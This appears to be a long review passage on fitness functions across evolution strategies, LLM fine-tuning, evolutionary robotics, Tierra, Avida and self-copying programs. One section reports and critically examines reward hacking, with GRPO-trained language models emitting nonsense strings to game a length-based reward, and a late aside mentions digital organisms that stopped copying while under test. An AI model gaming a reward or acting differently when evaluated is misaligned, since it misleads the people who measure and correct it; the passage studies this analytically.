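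Robustness doesn't always win. In the simple replicator model of *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, steep populations beat flat ones in all but one competition. The steep population that lost was already close to the mutation rate at which it could no longer maintain itself. Speed and robustness can also coexist. According to *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy*, organisms whose genes interact less and each affect fewer traits can withstand more mutation and stay on the higher peak.

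*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues that robustness is itself a component of fitness, so that at high mutation rates the flattest organism is the fittest. This seems better than saying that the less fit beat the fitter, which is true only if fitness means copying speed. At those mutation rates, the slow organisms had the higher realised fitness.

### Evolution strategies

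In digital organisms, robustness becomes an advantage without anyone asking for it. In evolution strategies, a family of methods for tuning lists of numbers, it is part of what the method maximises. Ingo Rechenberg's version from the 1960s made one altered offspring from one parent and kept the better of the two. The version that researchers now apply to neural networks keeps a single parent, a list of parameters θ, and never promotes an offspring to replace it. Each generation, the program makes N copies of the parent, adds random noise to all the parameters of each copy, and scores the copies. It then shifts the parent towards the noise that went with high scores and away from the noise that went with low ones:

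$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here εᵢ is the noise for copy i before scaling by σ, the noise size, and α sets the step length. Zᵢ is the copy's score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose there is one parameter and two copies, with noise of +1 and −1 and scores of 3 and 1. The weights Z are then +1 and −1, and the parent moves by α in the positive direction. The low-scoring copy contributes as much to this step as the high-scoring one, because its negative weight reverses its noise.

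Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, write the quantity that such a method maximises as

$$F_\sigma(\theta) = \operatorname{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[F(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\big]$$

This is the expected score after a random perturbation, where F is the ordinary score. If the update uses raw scores instead of Z and includes a factor of 1/σ, its average direction is exactly that of the gradient (the direction of steepest increase) of F_σ. Using the standardised weights mainly changes the step length. The numbers from the earlier effective fitness example apply here too. Parameters that score 10, but score nothing after half of all perturbations, have an expected score of 5. Parameters that score 8, but score nothing after one perturbation in ten, have an expected score of 7.2, so the method favours them.

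### Fine-tuning language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune all the parameters of seven language models, with only 30 randomly perturbed copies per generation. The models had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Until recently, most researchers assumed that random perturbation could not work on models with billions of parameters, because there are too many directions to try. The main task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that reaches a target. They compared the results with those of reinforcement learning methods, including GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. Evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, against about 21 for GRPO.

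It was unclear how such a small population could be enough, and a follow-up from the same laboratory made this more puzzling. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that partway through training, all 30 copies scored worse than the parent, generation after generation, while the parent kept improving. Rechenberg's original rule would have made no further progress at that point, because no offspring scored better than the parent.

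Their explanation is that in a space with billions of dimensions, all random perturbations have nearly the same length and so do about the same amount of general damage. The copies differ mostly in whether their noise happened to point in a useful direction. If the parent scores 50 and the copies score between 40 and 44, the copies at 44 still indicate a useful direction. Averaging preserves the useful part of the noise and cancels much of the rest. With the settings Dailey and colleagues used, the resulting step is about a tenth as long as a single perturbation, so it does far less damage. The parent also improved, but less, when they moved it along the single best perturbation, scaled down to the same length.

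Other researchers have tried to reduce the computing resources that evolution strategies need. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds the noise for each matrix of weights from two much smaller matrices. This changes the distribution of the noise, and so might change what the method maximises. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, showed that EGGROLL still recovers the exact gradient when the objective is quadratic. They also tested a variant that needs half as many evaluations per direction. On models of up to 14 billion parameters, it did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings, given the same training time.

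Independent comparisons with GRPO have been less favourable to evolution strategies than the original one. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on four tasks, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. Most of the gaps were under five points, but on Countdown one model reached 37.6% with GRPO and 15.2% with evolution strategies. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) used a newer model with 4 billion parameters, and evolution strategies beat GRPO on all four tasks when run for 300 generations. The ranking probably depends on the model and on how carefully each method is tuned.

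Both groups found that evolution strategies moved the model's parameters much further than GRPO did, about 90 to 110 times as far in Hoy and colleagues' runs. Most of this movement was a random walk in directions that had little to do with the task. Abdi and colleagues found that a model's performance on an unrelated test kept falling long after the model had stopped improving on Countdown. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in sequence, its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose slightly with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, the model trained with evolution strategies scored higher.

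Ba and colleagues dispute that large movements must cause forgetting, because the models in their runs largely kept their other abilities. They attribute the earlier losses to overfitting on small training sets. They also found that GRPO gained more than evolution strategies when a model had one attempt at each question, but less when it had 16 or 32. Evolution strategies favour a whole neighbourhood of models, which may help preserve a range of ways to reach an answer.

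### Does it exploit rewards less?

Qiu and colleagues also claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the designer did not want. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to give concise answers. The score depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of a short correct answer, so for "Name one primary color", three meaningless characters would score as well as "Red". GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless a sufficiently large penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. Evolution strategies reached a similar average reward without such a penalty and did not produce nonsense in any run.

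Qiu and colleagues' explanation follows from the smoothed objective. If an exploit works only for precise parameter values, most perturbations will break it, so its expected score will be low. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It comes from one model on one task, with four runs of each setting, and they did not measure whether the nonsense solutions were fragile. Nobody else appears to have published a test of the claim.

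Their supporting measurements are also open to question. They found that evolution strategies changed the model's outputs less than GRPO for a given reward. But Hoy and colleagues found more off-task change when they trained on several tasks in sequence, and concluded that this advantage does not always hold.

The argument also covers only fragile exploits. Smoothing penalises a solution whose neighbours score badly, whether or not the designer wanted that solution. If a model can collect the reward by always giving the same three-letter answer, and most slightly altered models would do the same, that exploit has a high expected score and evolution strategies should favour it. A convincing test would include both robust and fragile exploits.

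## Fitness functions for robots and simulated bodies

To score a robot, the designer has to choose what to measure and which instrument to measure it with. The instrument may be on the robot or fixed above the arena. In simulation, the designer doesn't have to choose an instrument, because the program that moves the simulated body already holds every position and speed.

Floreano and Urzelai (2000), in *Evolutionary Robots*, point out that nobody can derive a fitness function from a description of the behaviour they want. Most designers guess one, try it and adjust it. Floreano and Urzelai's "fitness space" places any function on three axes so that designers can compare functions and notice what they have assumed, but it doesn't give a method for deriving one.

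### Fitness space

The first axis runs from functional measures, which score the mechanisms that cause a behaviour, to behavioural measures, which score its effects. In an early experiment on a walking robot, Lewis and colleagues first rewarded controllers that oscillated at close to a chosen frequency and amplitude, which they could do only because they already knew what rhythm would make the legs walk. A behavioural function for the same robot would score the distance it covered. The functional measure is more likely to produce the gait the designer had in mind, but its score would not change if a worn part made the robot veer, because the rhythm would still be correct. The distance score would drop, and selection would favour controllers that compensate, but a robot scored on distance may crawl instead of walk.

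The second axis runs from explicit to implicit. A function is more explicit the more constraints a person has put into it, and the number of terms is a rough guide. This differs from the earlier sense of "explicit", which covered any formula used to decide who reproduces. Floreano and Urzelai put a formula with a single term close to the implicit end. Organisms that reproduce whenever their energy passes a threshold, like the programs on Sannier and Goodman's grid, are even closer to that end.

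The third axis, from external to internal, concerns whether the robot could measure the scored quantities itself. Battery level and sensor readings are internal, while the exact distance to an obstacle is external because measuring it takes a camera or a positioning system. A function with external terms may be easy to use in simulation but impossible to use where the robot will work.

External measures also tend to reflect how the task looks to an onlooker. Floreano and colleagues evolved predator robots to catch prey robots, and scored both on the time until contact, which the robots' own clocks could measure. Earlier simulations by other researchers had used the distance between the two. When Floreano's group repeated the experiment in simulation and measured the best predators by distance, all scored very badly, although they were good at catching prey. The prey was faster, so chasing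 it rarely worked, and the predators had evolved to wait by a wall or to attack only from certain positions, which a distance score would have selected against.

Floreano and Urzelai compare two imaginary functions for a legged robot:

$$f_1 = 2a + bd \qquad\qquad f_2 = c + d$$

Here *a* rewards a chosen rhythm in the leg controller, *b* is the distance covered, *c* is the current sent to the motors, and *d* is high when a sensor under the belly is clear of the floor. The first function may produce an efficient gait, but it needs tracking equipment for *b* and prior knowledge for *a*. The second needs neither, and is more behavioural, more implicit and more internal. It also doesn't reward travel, so a robot could score well by moving on the spot. Floreano and Urzelai accept this because they are interested in unplanned behaviour, but a designer who wanted a robot to walk across a room probably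 would not.

### Obstacle avoidance

Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, evolved a neural network to drive a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 55 millimetres across, round a narrow looped corridor. They argued that an autonomous robot should not depend on an outside operator even while it is developing, so its score should use only quantities measured on the robot. At each time step the score was

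$$\Phi = V\,(1-\sqrt{\Delta v})\,(1-i)$$

V is the average speed of the two wheels, Δv is the difference between their speeds, and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor. All three are scaled from 0 to 1. Because the terms are multiplied, a robot that stands still, spins on the spot or presses against a wall scores close to zero regardless of the other two terms. The square root heavily penalises even slight turns. At a speed of 0.8 with nothing nearby, the robot scores 0.8 if it drives straight, 0.64 if Δv is 0.04, and 0.4 if Δv is 0.25.

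Floreano and Mondada report in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* that the robots evolved to perform the task in fewer than 100 generations of about 40 minutes each. By about the fiftieth generation, the best robots could complete laps of the corridor without touching the walls.

This function is internal, but its place on the first axis is less clear. Silva, Correia and Christensen (2016), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, give the speed of a robot's wheel as an example of a functional measure, but Floreano and Urzelai label the state of the motors behavioural in their own example of a legged robot. The placement seems to depend on whether one regards a turning wheel as something the robot does or as a means of doing something else.

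A cable connected the Khepera to a workstation, which ran the neural network and the genetic algorithm and calculated fitness. "Internal" therefore means that the measurements come from the robot, even if another machine combines them into a fitness score.

### The light-switching task

The controller in the corridor received all eight proximity readings and set the wheel speeds, so it had access to everything that went into its score. In a later experiment, the controller did not have access to the most important part of its score. Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, put a Khepera with a simple camera in a rectangular arena. One end had a lamp with a grey patch of floor beneath it. The other had a black patch of floor with a black stripe on the wall above it, and the robot switched the lamp on by driving over the black patch.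 Each trial began with the lamp off and the robot in a random position, and lasted 500 cycles of a tenth of a second. The score was the share of those cycles that the robot spent on the grey patch while the lamp was on.

A light sensor under the robot read the colour of the floor and sent it to a host computer, which switched on the lamp and calculated the score. The neural network received only proximity, ambient light and the camera view. Without the floor reading, it could not tell grey floor from white and had to rely on correlates of being on the grey patch, such as brightness, which was a proxy in the same sense as in the red-berry forager example.

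The experiment mainly compared two kinds of controller. In one, the genotype fixed the strength of every connection for life. In the other, each life began with small random strengths, and the genotype supplied only rules for changing them according to the activity of the neurons at either end, without a reward signal. The adaptive controllers reached a score of about 0.6, against 0.5 for the fixed ones. They also matched the fixed controllers' best score in 40 generations, while the fixed controllers took more than 100. A third group, which had inherited strengths with random noise added throughout life, scored only 0.1 to 0.2. This suggests that the adaptive rules did more than change the strengths at random.

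The adaptive robots drove fairly directly to the switch and then to the lamp, while the fixed ones looped round the arena and drifted towards each. According to a footnote that gives no figures, both did much worse with the camera input disabled. Floreano and Urzelai conclude that the robots were not finding the switch by random search. The test does not establish that they were looking at the stripe, the most obvious target, because vision might also have helped them steer.

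They then moved controllers to a Koala, a larger robot with six wheels and different proximity sensors, without evolving them further. An adaptive controller averaged 0.322 over ten trials and a fixed one 0.071. These controllers had evolved in a simulation of the Khepera, so their scores are not directly comparable with those from the first arena.

After the transfer, a laser positioning system located the Koala, and the computer used that position to control the lamp and calculate the score. The task was the same and the network still had no floor reading, but by Floreano and Urzelai's definition a score that had been internal was now at least partly external. The third axis therefore cannot show whether an agent has an internal objective, since a sensor on the robot may be used to calculate the score without sending its readings to the controller.

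### Seven classes and the bootstrap problem

Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, sort functions by how much the designer must already know about the solution. Their seven classes run from the most knowledge to the least:

| Class | Prior knowledge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | Copy a human operator's recorded commands |
| Behavioural | High | Turn when the front sensors detect something |
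| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | Reward a simple skill, then a harder one |
| Tailored | Moderate | Reach the light, with extra credit for facing it |
| Environmental incremental | Moderate | Keep the function but add obstacles |
| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Reach a goal while rivals get in the way |
| Aggregate | Very low | Count the objects in the nest at the end |

The survey uses "behavioural" in nearly the opposite sense to Floreano and Urzelai. In the survey, a behavioural function scores how the robot acts, whereas in Floreano and Urzelai's fitness space it scores what those actions accomplish. Counting objects in a nest is therefore behavioural in fitness space but aggregate in the survey. The survey calls the obstacle-avoidance function behavioural because it scores wheel speeds and sensor readings without measuring whether the robot got round the corridor.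 It lists the light-switching experiment, which Floreano and Urzelai call completely behavioural, as tailored.

A fitness function that builds in a lot of the designer's knowledge of the task can amount to a program. Jakobi evolved an eight-legged robot with a function that rewarded one pattern of movement when nothing was near, others when an object was on the left or right, and backing away when the bumper was pressed. Nelson and colleagues say this was a roundabout way of programming a solution the designer already knew.

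Designers write such detailed functions because simple ones often give every candidate in the first generation the same score. Suppose the score is the number of objects in the nest, the objects are scarce, and random neural networks control the first generation of robots. Almost certainly, no robot will find an object, pick it up and carry it to the nest, so every candidate scores zero and parents are selected at random. This is called the bootstrap problem, and Nelson and colleagues describe such a population as "sub-minimally competent".

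The light-switching task could easily have had this problem, since a robot that did only half the sequence scored nothing. It probably avoided the problem because the arena was small enough for a wandering robot to cross both patches by luck. Floreano and Urzelai also tried fixed controllers with a compressed genotype that gave all connections into a neuron the same strength, and these scored zero throughout. They plausibly blame the encoding, but a designer could not have told from the scores alone whether the encoding contained no good controller or selection had never had any differences in score to act on.

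One remedy is to change the function in stages. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff wanted a camera-guided robot to approach a triangle on a wall and avoid a rectangle. They first rewarded distance from the opposite wall, then closeness to a single target, and finally closeness to the triangle and distance from the rectangle. Each stage took 20 generations, and the final controllers succeeded. However, the designer now has to choose the intermediate tasks as well as the final one, and evolution may never try a better sequence.

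Partial credit can also steer evolution the wrong way. If a robot must reach a light in a maze, rewarding it for being close to the light can penalise the correct path, which may lead away from the light first. Silva and colleagues describe an alternative called novelty search, which rewards a robot for ending up somewhere that earlier robots did not. The review *Evolutionary Robotics* (2015) reports that novelty search has repeatedly worked better than rewarding performance, with the performance measure used only to recognise a solution once it appears. The designer still has to write a novelty score, but it compares each robot with earlier ones and contains very little information about the task.

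Aggregate functions work best when even a random controller achieves something. Of the ten experiments on real robots that Nelson and colleagues list in this class, nine were about getting a body to move or fly. A random gait will usually shift a robot a little, so the first generation already has unequal scores. Such functions also suit simulations in which the body evolves along with its controller, since a designer can't prescribe a leg rhythm without knowing how many legs there will be. Lipson and Pollack evolved moving bodies this way and built the fittest one with additive manufacturing. (A score for movement can also reward a tall body for falling over, as Karl Sims's simulated creatures did.)

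### The arena is part of the specification

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that designers also put knowledge into sensors, training environments and starting conditions, although their classes consider only the function. A second experiment in Floreano and Mondada's homing paper shows how much this can leave out. They removed the term for driving straight, leaving

$$\Phi = V(1-i)$$

A robot could now score reasonably well by spinning in open space. But it also had a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps, and a charging area in one corner under a tower of lamps. Entering this area recharged the battery at once, but the robot scored nothing while it was there, and its total life was limited to 150 steps. A robot that never recharged could score for only 50 steps, while one that recharged twice could score for nearly three times as long. The robots evolved to leave the charger, drive about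 and return before the battery ran out.

Floreano and Mondada correctly present homing as complex behaviour that the fitness function did not specify, but the battery, the charger and the limit on lifespan specified much of it. The function became more implicit in the sense that it had fewer terms, although the experimenters had set up the environment so that homing would increase fitness. Using the same formula in an arena without a charger would set a different task.

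Floreano and Urzelai warn that if a robot always starts from the same place, it may quickly reach a high score with a behaviour that fails from anywhere else. The light-switching robots started from random positions, so a memorised route would not have worked well.

Trial length can determine whether two robots' scores differ at all. Suppose one light-switching robot takes 200 cycles to reach the grey patch with the lamp on, another takes 300, and both then stay there. In a trial of 500 cycles they score 0.6 and 0.4. In a trial of 2,000 they score 0.9 and 0.85, so speed hardly matters if selection depends on the size of the scores. In a trial of 150 both score zero. The adaptive controllers had to organise their connections within the same 500 cycles, so selection favoured those that adapted quickly, although no term in the function measured adaptation.

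The robot's body also affects which behaviour evolves. The obstacle-avoidance formula gives the same score for driving forwards and backwards, but the Khepera has six proximity sensors at the front and two at the back. Robots that drove backwards tended to get stuck in corners they could not detect, and they soon disappeared from the population.

Environmental incremental evolution deliberately uses this by keeping the fitness function the same and making the environment harder. Pasemann and colleagues, for example, added obstacles and removed lights as their robots learned to find a light source, though they also changed the function partway through. This approach constrains the solution less than rewarding each sub-skill would. But someone still chooses the sequence of arenas, and Nelson and colleagues say it is unclear how far that choice shaped the result in another such experiment, on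 collecting pegs.

Designers can also change the task without meaning to. Controllers that evolve in simulation often fail on the real robot, and a common remedy is to add noise to the least accurate parts of the simulation. *Evolutionary Robotics* calls such methods "goal refiners" because they restrict the search to solutions that still work when the methods are applied. A controller that needs precise sensor readings may work best on the real robot, but under enough simulated noise it will score badly and leave few descendants.

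## Systems with no written fitness function

In Floreano and Mondada's homing experiment, the battery and charger shaped what evolved, but a formula still determined which robots became parents. In systems without such a formula, candidates copy themselves, and selection arises because copying requires something scarce.

Suppose a computer's memory is full of self-copying programs, so each new copy overwrites an old program picked at random. Half the programs need 800 instructions to make a copy and half need 400, and all get equal processor time. The fast kind makes two of every three new copies, but at first it accounts for only half of the programs overwritten. Its share therefore rises and the slow kind eventually disappears, even though no code measures speed or compares the two kinds.

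### Tierra

Thomas Ray's Tierra has no written fitness function. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes it as a simulated computer with a block of memory, the "soup", that holds about 60,000 instructions. Each program in the soup has its own simulated processor. A program can write only in its own memory, but it can read and run other programs' code.

Ray designed the machine language so that random changes would break fewer programs than they do in ordinary machine code. It has only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses. To jump, a program gives a short pattern of ones and zeros, and the system looks for the nearest complementary pattern.

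A run starts with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, which can only copy itself. It locates the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It then requests a block of memory of that length, copies itself into the block one instruction at a time, and executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the copy its own processor. The first copy takes 839 steps.

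The "slicer" gives each program a short turn on the real processor. Once the memory is about 80% full, the "reaper" starts to kill programs from the top of a queue. Newborn programs join at the bottom. A program moves up a place when it executes an instruction that causes an error, and down a place when it successfully executes either of two difficult instructions. Programs therefore die mostly in order of age, but faulty ones die sooner.

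Variation comes from several kinds of error. The system flips one random bit in the soup for about every 10,000 instructions executed, and one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also occasionally execute incorrectly, so a command to add one may add two or nothing.

### Parasites and shorter programs

A single flipped bit can turn the pattern that marks the ancestor's copying routine into the pattern that marks the end of the program. The altered program measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only those. Its offspring lack the copying routine and cannot reproduce alone. But when they search for the routine's pattern, they may find it in a neighbour and run the neighbour's code on their own processor. Parasites like this typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

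Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the 45-instruction parasite. When Ray put the parasite among them, it reproduced a little and then died out, whereas it coexisted with the ancestor indefinitely. In some runs, parasites of 51 instructions later overcame this resistance. Other programs, called "hyper-parasites", exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite kept control of the parasite's processor and loaded it with the hyper-parasite's location and length, so that the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction.

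The remaining populations were genetically uniform. In them, Ray found 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only next to others of their kind, because each needed its neighbour to pass on a jump. Programs of 27 instructions then appeared between the cooperating ones and took control of the processor as it passed.

Copying also became more efficient. The shortest self-copying program had 22 instructions and took 146 steps to reproduce, while the ancestor took 5.75 times as many. At the end of another long run, Ray found a program that copied three instructions instead of one on each pass through its copying loop. Human programmers use the same technique, called loop unrolling, so that a program spends less time checking whether the loop has finished.

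Ray argues from these results that organisms in an evolving system should copy themselves. In most simulations, the simulator copies them according to criteria that a programmer chose, so selection can favour only what those criteria cover. In Tierra, anything that affects copying can come under selection. At first, that was mainly speed and freedom from errors. After the parasites appeared, resistance to them mattered too, and then ways round the resistance. This is what Ray meant by organisms that invent their own fitness functions. The phrase is loose, since the programs don't literally invent anything, but the observation is sound. Nobody could have given the 45-instruction parasite a correct score in advance, because it leaves no descendants when alone in the soup but reproduces faster than the ancestor when there are enough hosts and the soup favours short programs.

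### Avida

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993 at the California Institute of Technology. According to *Digital Evolution*, Adami credits Tierra with proving that computer programs could evolve, but he wanted a system for controlled experiments like those biologists run on bacteria. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that researchers can define the tasks that earn an organism extra processor time in Avida and set the rewards.

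The best-known experiment with Avida, described by Lenski, Ofria and colleagues in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, tested whether evolution could produce a feature that needs many parts working together. The feature was a logic function called EQU (for "equals"). To perform it, an organism reads two 32-bit strings and outputs a string with a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic operation in Avida's language is nand, which returns 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise 1. EQU needs at least five nand operations, plus other instructions to move the data between them.

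Each population lived on a grid with room for 3,600 organisms. When an organism finished copying itself, it put its offspring in a random neighbouring cell or in its own, killing any organism already there. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. It could not perform any logic functions.

Lenski and colleagues rewarded nine functions, and the reward doubled with each extra nand operation that a function needed. An organism that performed one of the two easiest ran its program twice as fast, and EQU made it run 32 times as fast. The rewards multiplied together, and each counted only once in a lifetime. Processor time also rose with genome length, so that long programs were not at a disadvantage merely for having more to copy. An organism's expected rate of reproduction was therefore proportional to

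$$w = \frac{L}{E}\,M$$

where L is the length of its genome, E is the number of instructions it executes to make one copy, and M is the product of its rewards. The first factor, L/E, comes from the work of copying. The second comes from the experimenters, and it can be enormous. For an organism that performs all nine functions, M is 2²⁵, or about 34 million.

A program in Avida still has to copy itself to leave descendants, because Avida does not score candidates and breed the best. Lenski and colleagues wrote a 19-instruction program that performs EQU but does not copy itself, so it would leave no descendants there. Ordinary genetic programming with EQU as the target would give it a perfect score and use it as a parent many times.

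The results depended heavily on which functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

The 360 populations covered every way of leaving out one or two of the eight simpler functions, and EQU evolved at least once in each case. No single function or pair was essential, but evolution needed some of them. When only EQU earned a reward, selection did not preserve the simpler functions it could be built from. This resembles the bootstrap problem with robots, where every candidate scores zero and selection stops, but organisms in Avida still competed to copy themselves quickly. The populations rewarded only for EQU evolved smaller genomes and shorter generations. They produced more genotypes than the populations with all nine rewards,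 about 21 million on average compared with 12 million.

Lenski and colleagues traced one successful line of descent in full. EQU appeared the 111th time an offspring differed from its parent. Of those 111 changes, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. The change just before EQU removed one of the simplest functions and cut fitness by more than half. When the experimenters reversed that earlier mutation in the first organism to perform EQU, it lost the ability to perform EQU.

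Some readers might object that the experimenters rigged the experiment by rewarding the simpler functions. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that their experiment confirmed this. That is a good answer for biology, but for an engineer the same result shows how much the evolution of EQU depended on the rewards set for simpler functions.

### Robots that pass on their genomes

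The same idea can work on robots, which can't build copies of themselves but can transmit the genome that controls them. In *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues introduced mEDEA, an algorithm for robots that must survive in an environment their designer knows nothing about. The designer therefore cannot write a suitable fitness function.

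Each robot drives using a small neural network whose weights are set by its current genome, and it continually broadcasts that genome over a short range. It stores the genomes it receives from other robots. After a fixed time it deletes its own genome, picks one from the store at random, mutates it slightly, and starts again. A robot that has received no genomes stays still until another robot comes within range.

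The choice is completely random, yet there is selection, because a genome that reaches more robots has more chances of being picked. If each robot stores a genome only once, the expected number of copies that genome i leaves is

$$w_i = \sum_{k\in R_i}\frac{1}{n_k}$$

where Rᵢ is the set of robots that received it and n_k is the number of genomes in robot k's store. If every store holds five genomes, a genome that reaches ten robots leaves two copies on average, and one that reaches three leaves 0.6. If every broadcast reached the whole population, each of N genomes would be in N − 1 stores of N − 1 genomes, and would leave exactly one copy on average however its robot behaved. Bredeche and colleagues accordingly warn that selection disappears if every robot receives every genome. Selection in mEDEA therefore depends on the limited range of the radio.

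Bredeche and colleagues tested the algorithm with 100 simulated robots in an arena with obstacles. For the first 75 generations, the robots needed only to meet one another. Then they suddenly needed food as well. Each robot used one unit of energy per step, and if it ran out, it halted and its genome was lost. The two requirements could conflict, because looking for food might keep a robot away from the others. Bredeche and colleagues report that the algorithm coped with the change, and they also ran it on 20 real robots. They measured success by the number of active robots, but no robot used that number to choose a genome.

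Such a system selects only for survival and spreading, which is a limitation if the designer also wants a task done. *Comparison of Selection Methods in On-line Distributed Evolutionary Robotics* (2015) credits mEDEA with showing that pressure from the environment alone can maintain a certain level of adaptation. It adds that MONEE, an extension that rewards task performance, did better when robots had to collect several kinds of item. *Evolution of a Functionally Diverse Swarm via a Novel Decentralised Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2018) uses a later version of mEDEA with a fitness function, because its robots have a task. Adding a fitness function does not remove the pressure to spread.

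### Replicators from random programs

Tierra and Avida both start from a program that someone wrote to copy itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked whether self-copying programs would appear without one. They started with a soup of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, and ran them in a variant of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. In this variant, ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and programs can overwrite themselves and each other. At each interaction, the computer picked two programs at random, joined them end to end, ran the result as one program for a limited time, and split it back into two.

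In some runs, a program eventually appears that copies itself over whatever it is joined to, and its copies soon fill the soup. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected this by compressing the soup, since a soup full of copies compresses far better than random bytes. They found this in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds of interaction, and about as often when they turned off random mutation.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also checked whether the replicators had been there from the start. After 128 rounds, replicators had taken over only three of 1,000 soups. When they planted a hand-written replicator in each soup, it took over within 128 rounds 22% of the time. Together, these figures suggest that at most about 1.4% of random soups contain a replicator at the start, far too few to explain the 40%. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mainly because the programs modify themselves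 and one another.

Replicators did not appear in every language. None appeared in billions of executions of SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, although hand-written ones spread well. The shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes, or 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. They suspect that the length of the simplest replicator largely determines whether one will appear.

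Random search for self-copying programs is an older idea. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out that John Koza had found self-replicating programs among random programs in the language Lisp. In July 2026, an overlapping team at Google challenged the explanation given in 2024. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, had built a detector that tests programs one at a time, by running each against random neighbours through several generations and counting how many bytes survive. They could therefore record the first replicator in a soup even if it died out. They then compared the soup with random sampling, in which programs never interact:

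| Source of programs | Programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5,000,000 |
| Uniformly random bytes | 29,000,000 |
| Half instructions, half other bytes | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 counted as an instruction | 94,000 |

The number 64 helps because it is the distance between the starts of two joined programs. With that last mixture, random sampling needed about a fiftieth as many programs as the soup. The paper's figure of 25 times fewer seems to be based on interactions, each of which alters two programs. Gradual mutation also needed fewer programs than the soup if the new bytes came from the same mixture, even when only one byte in 200 changed at each step. Mutation with uniformly random bytes was far slower, needing 950 million programs.

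A half-and-half mixture of instructions and other bytes outperformed the soup by a factor of ten. People chose that mixture, an advantage the soup did not have, but choosing it takes very little knowledge of replicators. The claim that interaction is an especially good way to discover replicators therefore looks weak.

Knierim and colleagues found that replicators need interaction to spread. A replicator that never runs beside another program has nothing to overwrite, so its ability to copy itself doesn't change what the population contains. When they also blocked interactions in which programs built longer sequences from pieces copied earlier, replicators still appeared but did not take over the soup.

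### Who writes the rules

People often describe systems with no written fitness function as having no objective. The strongest reason for doing so is Norman Packard's contrast between extrinsic and intrinsic adaptation. Taylor, in *Creativity in Evolution*, groups a 1988 model of Packard's with Tierra, among systems that abandon the idea of evolving towards a high-level goal. With an extrinsic fitness function, a population climbs towards a peak that somebody defined beforehand and generally stays there once it arrives. Taylor makes much the same point about populations that compete at a set task, since they can get better at that task but cannot develop a new one. With intrinsic selection, organisms succeed by getting limited resources before others do. Each newcomer changes the conditions the others face, so an organism's fitness can change while the organism stays the same.

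Somebody still has to write the rules of copying, death and supply, and in Tierra one number in those rules can determine whether short or long programs have the advantage. Ray could make the length of a program's turn proportional to its genome length raised to a chosen power. The 80-instruction ancestor needs 839 steps to copy itself, and the shortest evolved replicator, with 22 instructions, needs 146. If all turns are equal (a power of zero), the short program makes 5.75 copies for each copy the ancestor makes. With a power of one, the ancestor's turns are 3.6 times as long, and the short program's advantage falls to about 1.6. With a power of two, the ancestor makes 2.3 copies for each copy the short program makes. Programs shrank to between 22 and 30 instructions under settings that favoured small size. When Ray favoured large size instead, programs usually grew to several hundred instructions,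 and in one run to more than 23,000.

The parasites also owed a good deal to the design. Ray let programs run each other's code, and in the ancestor the patterns for "copying routine" and "end" differed by a single bit. Taylor says that parasites emerged only because Tierra's design made them very easy for evolution to find. Avida's designers had an influence that they didn't intend. Adami recalled that errors in an early version of the software sent evolution off in strange directions overnight. (Avida's experimenters can also add tests and penalties of their own, and a later section describes organisms that evolved to stop copying themselves while under test.)

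This reply shows that designers influence what evolves, but not that the rules are a fitness function. A fitness function can score a candidate before it breeds, whereas Tierra's rules give the 45-instruction parasite no score until the other contents of the soup are specified. Ray could choose whether to favour short programs, but he could not have told from the slicer and the reaper that some of them would live by running their neighbours' code.

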